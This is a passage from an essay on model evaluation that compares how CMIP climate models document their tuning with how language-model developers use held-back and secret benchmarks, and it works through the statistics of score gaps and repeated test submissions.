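In CMIP6, groups documented their models on a form from ES-DOC (2018), a service that collects descriptions of climate models. In the section on tuning, groups had to describe their main targets and any setting they had pushed to its limit to fix a fault. Listing the observed trends they had used, such as twentieth-century warming, was optional.

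CMIP (2024) acknowledged that modelling groups had complained that the documentation took too long, and that completion was low. For CMIP7, the organisers introduced a shorter form called Essential Model Documentation. CMIP will not register a model or publish its results without it.

The new form is easier to complete partly because it covers less. CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* explains that the form records a model's grids, its components and how they are connected. CMIP (2026) lists the required fields in a model's overall description, which include its name, family, release year and published references, but not its tuning targets. Hassell and Levavasseur (2024), in *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7*, leave further detail to those references and to separate documentation. A group can therefore meet the requirement without stating whether it tuned to the warming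 record, although many may explain this in their papers.

Adding a question to the form would fix much of this. Groups could mark each common target, such as the energy balance or the century's warming, as "tuned to", "checked during development" or "not used". The middle option matters because a team that looks at a result and keeps working until it improves has tuned to it in the broad sense. The answers would still depend on the team's memory and honesty, and they would not show how far the models disagree.

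CMIP7 will make the radiative forcing side of the trade-off easier to see. Dunne and colleagues describe the three compulsory experiments that measure each model's forcing, with sea temperatures fixed at pre-industrial values. The first keeps all other conditions pre-industrial too, the second adds all the human influences of 2021, and the third quadruples carbon dioxide.

Comparing the results with each model's sensitivity could still miss the trade-off found in CMIP6 between cloud feedback and aerosols' effect on clouds, because the compulsory experiments give only the total human forcing. Experiments that isolate aerosols are optional.

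### The same methods for language models

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a held-back observation is a set of questions its developers have not seen. Test-makers can write new questions, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did for school arithmetic, or keep the questions secret and publish only the scores. Developers can also hold back tests, as the Olmo 3 team did in 2025.

Fresh questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a fall in one model's score proves little, and comparing models is more useful. If two models both scored 80 per cent on the old questions and now score 78 and 70, a change in difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap, provided there are enough questions. Suppose that on 30 per cent of the new questions, one model is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about √(0.30 ÷ number of questions),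 which is 5.5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.6 with 1,200. The 8-point gap would therefore be only weak evidence of a real difference between the models with 100 questions, but strong evidence with 1,200.

Outsiders can't check a secret test for wrong answers or unclear questions. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the test-maker has to send the questions there, so the developer could record them. Regularly replacing the questions reduces this risk, but the test-maker then has to run older models again to keep the scores comparable.

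Publishing the result for each question takes less work, because the test-maker already has the data. Luo and colleagues (2026) used such records to find models with almost equal total scores that succeeded on different questions. A test-maker can also do this for a secret test by publishing question numbers without the questions. But these results can only reveal disagreement on the benchmark itself, so they would not have revealed much about the 100 copies of BERT, which mostly gave the same answers on the standard test but differed on another.

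To find that kind of disagreement, developers need to take several versions that tie on the benchmark and test them on something else. Training a large model many times would cost too much, but developers can train small models repeatedly or keep the near-ties they already have. In 2026, for example, the developers of the German and English model had nine nearly tied candidates. Testing all nine on other tasks before choosing one would have shown whether they were interchangeable. However, saved versions from one training run share a history, so they may differ less than separately trained models would.

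A rare problem can easily be absent from a handful of versions. If one training run in five ends in an unwanted shortcut, the chance that the shortcut never appears is about one in three with five runs and about one in nine with ten. Adding more runs will not expose a shortcut that they all share.

The most direct method is to test models on the work they are meant to do, as Epoch AI did with its own staff's tasks in 2026. A law firm could give two models with the same benchmark score a sample of past contracts and have its lawyers mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. Marking takes time, so these tests tend to be small, and the result may not apply to another firm. The sample has to include difficult and unusual cases, since two models may do equally well on the routine ones.

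### When a held-back test becomes a target

All these tests lose value if developers use them repeatedly to choose between models. A developer who revises a model until it passes a held-back test has tuned the model to that test, even without seeing the questions, because the score alone is enough to decide which version to keep. For example, Meta could compare private versions on Chatbot Arena without knowing what users would ask next.

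Passing a held-back test quickly becomes weaker evidence that a model is sound when teams can submit several versions. In the earlier example, half of the teams build sound models, which pass 80 per cent of the time, and half build flawed ones, which pass 20 per cent of the time. Now suppose that each team can submit several versions, each with an independent chance of passing, and publishes one that passes.

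| Versions each team can try | Flawed teams that get a pass | Chance that a published model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

After ten attempts, a pass is no stronger evidence than the tuned match in the earlier example. Versions of a real model resemble one another, so ten of them may count as fewer than ten independent attempts. But developers also learn from each failure, which makes the next version more likely to pass whether or not the model is sound.

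Reuse does not always do this much damage, as the stable ranking of ImageNet models showed. The risk is greatest when developers choose among many versions with similar scores, because small advantages that apply only to the test can then determine their choice.

Developers can protect a test by using it only once, after they have made all their choices, and by reporting how many versions they tried. Test-makers can limit the number of attempts and replace the questions. Climate scientists have fewer options because there is only one historical record. The CMIP7 historical simulations run to 2021, seven years longer than those in CMIP6, but natural variation can hide a model's errors over such a short period, and modellers already know what happened in those years. Modellers can also generate synthetic data, choosing new true settings for every test, but these data can test only the tuning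 method, not the model's formulas.
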